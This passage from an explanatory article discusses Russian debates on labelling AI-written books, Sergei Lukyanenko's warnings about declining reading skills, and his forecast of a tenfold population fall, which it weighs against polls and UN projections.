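Readers who prefer human authors can act on that preference only if they know which books people wrote. In *Читателям объяснили важность маркировки созданных алгоритмами произведений*, RT (2026) reports that Polina Baimanova, who runs Litres's own content, called labelling AI-written books an important condition of transparency. The Russian government said in February 2026 that it was drafting a law on AI that would include labelling rules. Any such rule will have to define how much AI help requires a label, and the Rideró survey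 shows how hard that is. If spelling corrections counted, a large share of books would soon carry the label and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

Vesti reports that some publishing houses' contracts require authors to guarantee the "purity" of their material. This protects the publishers' own lists but doesn't affect self-published books.

In April 2026 Vladimir Medinsky, head of the Writers' Union of Russia and an aide to President Putin, said the union would run its own checks on applicants for AI use if suitable mechanisms could be developed, according to www1.ru's *AI has already reached literature*. He called AI in literature a "harsh reality" that writers have to live with. Suitable mechanisms would be difficult to develop because fine-tuning makes machine prose hard to detect, and a false alarm could keep an honest applicant out. The checks would also have little effect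 on the market Lukyanenko described, because nobody needs to join the union to sell a space opera online.

### His warnings about reading and thinking

In October 2026 Lukyanenko told Nauka Mail that people who rely on AI could lose basic skills, as Sokova reported. He expected those who can still do complex analysis to become the elite and the most sought-after specialists, while those who rely wholly on algorithms risk ending up on the margins of the labour market. He admitted that he had no universal remedy, but recommended interactive textbooks and more imaginative homework, such as the poem about the life of worms that his children's biology teacher had pupils write.

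A week later he told Vesti that reading was becoming something only a few people do. He said that in the past an educated elite read while the population was illiterate, and that now part of the population can get by while functionally illiterate. Aleshin reports that Lukyanenko wanted psychologists, teachers and writers to design a reading programme for children. Children would start at seven to ten with books about problems they recognise, and wouldn't read *Eugene Onegin* until 12 or 13. He thought a modern child might find Jules Verne unbearably dull, and praised current Russian science fiction for children and teenagers. Here popular fiction is the way into serious reading, a much better role than it has in the TASS interview.

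Polls don't show reading in decline. The state pollster VTsIOM found in November 2025 that 66% of Russian adults read books, up from 61% in 2017 and 48% in 2014. These figures are self-reported, and people can overstate how much they read. In a Litres survey from February 2026, half of the respondents born between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s said they read for more than an hour a day, yet the average respondent of that age had finished one to three books in six months. VTsIOM also asked about reading habits, whereas Lukyanenko was talking about reading ability, and people who read every week can still struggle with a difficult argument.

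If he is right about literacy, his forecast for light fiction needs adjusting, because people who read poorly are unlikely to buy two novels a month, whoever writes them. Vagner similarly expects literature to stop being a mass art and new works to reach only small audiences. Mass-market stories could survive in audio, which is much easier for the audience and already accounts for 31% of Russia's digital book market.

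### His forecast about population and work

At the "Creating the Future" symposium in November, Lukyanenko spoke about society as a whole. According to Life.ru, he forecast that most people would have to look for an occupation, along with the tenfold fall in population. The Russian word *zanyatie* can mean a pastime as well as a job, so he may have meant how people will fill their days as much as unemployment. Moskva 24 adds that he saw a risk of humanity losing its reason to develop further. He didn't recommend giving up AI, since a country that refuses to develop it would risk falling behind.

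A tenfold fall in population within a century would be extreme. It would mean a decline of about 2.3% every year, from roughly 8.2 billion people to 820 million. With 30 years between generations, each generation would have to be half the size of the one before, so women worldwide would have to average around one child each, starting now. A few countries have birth rates that low, but the United Nations' central projection from 2024 is about 10.2 billion people in 2100. Robots on farms might remove one reason for having large families, as Lukyanenko argued, but most of the world's people have already left farming or are leaving it, and the UN projection accounts for falling birth rates.
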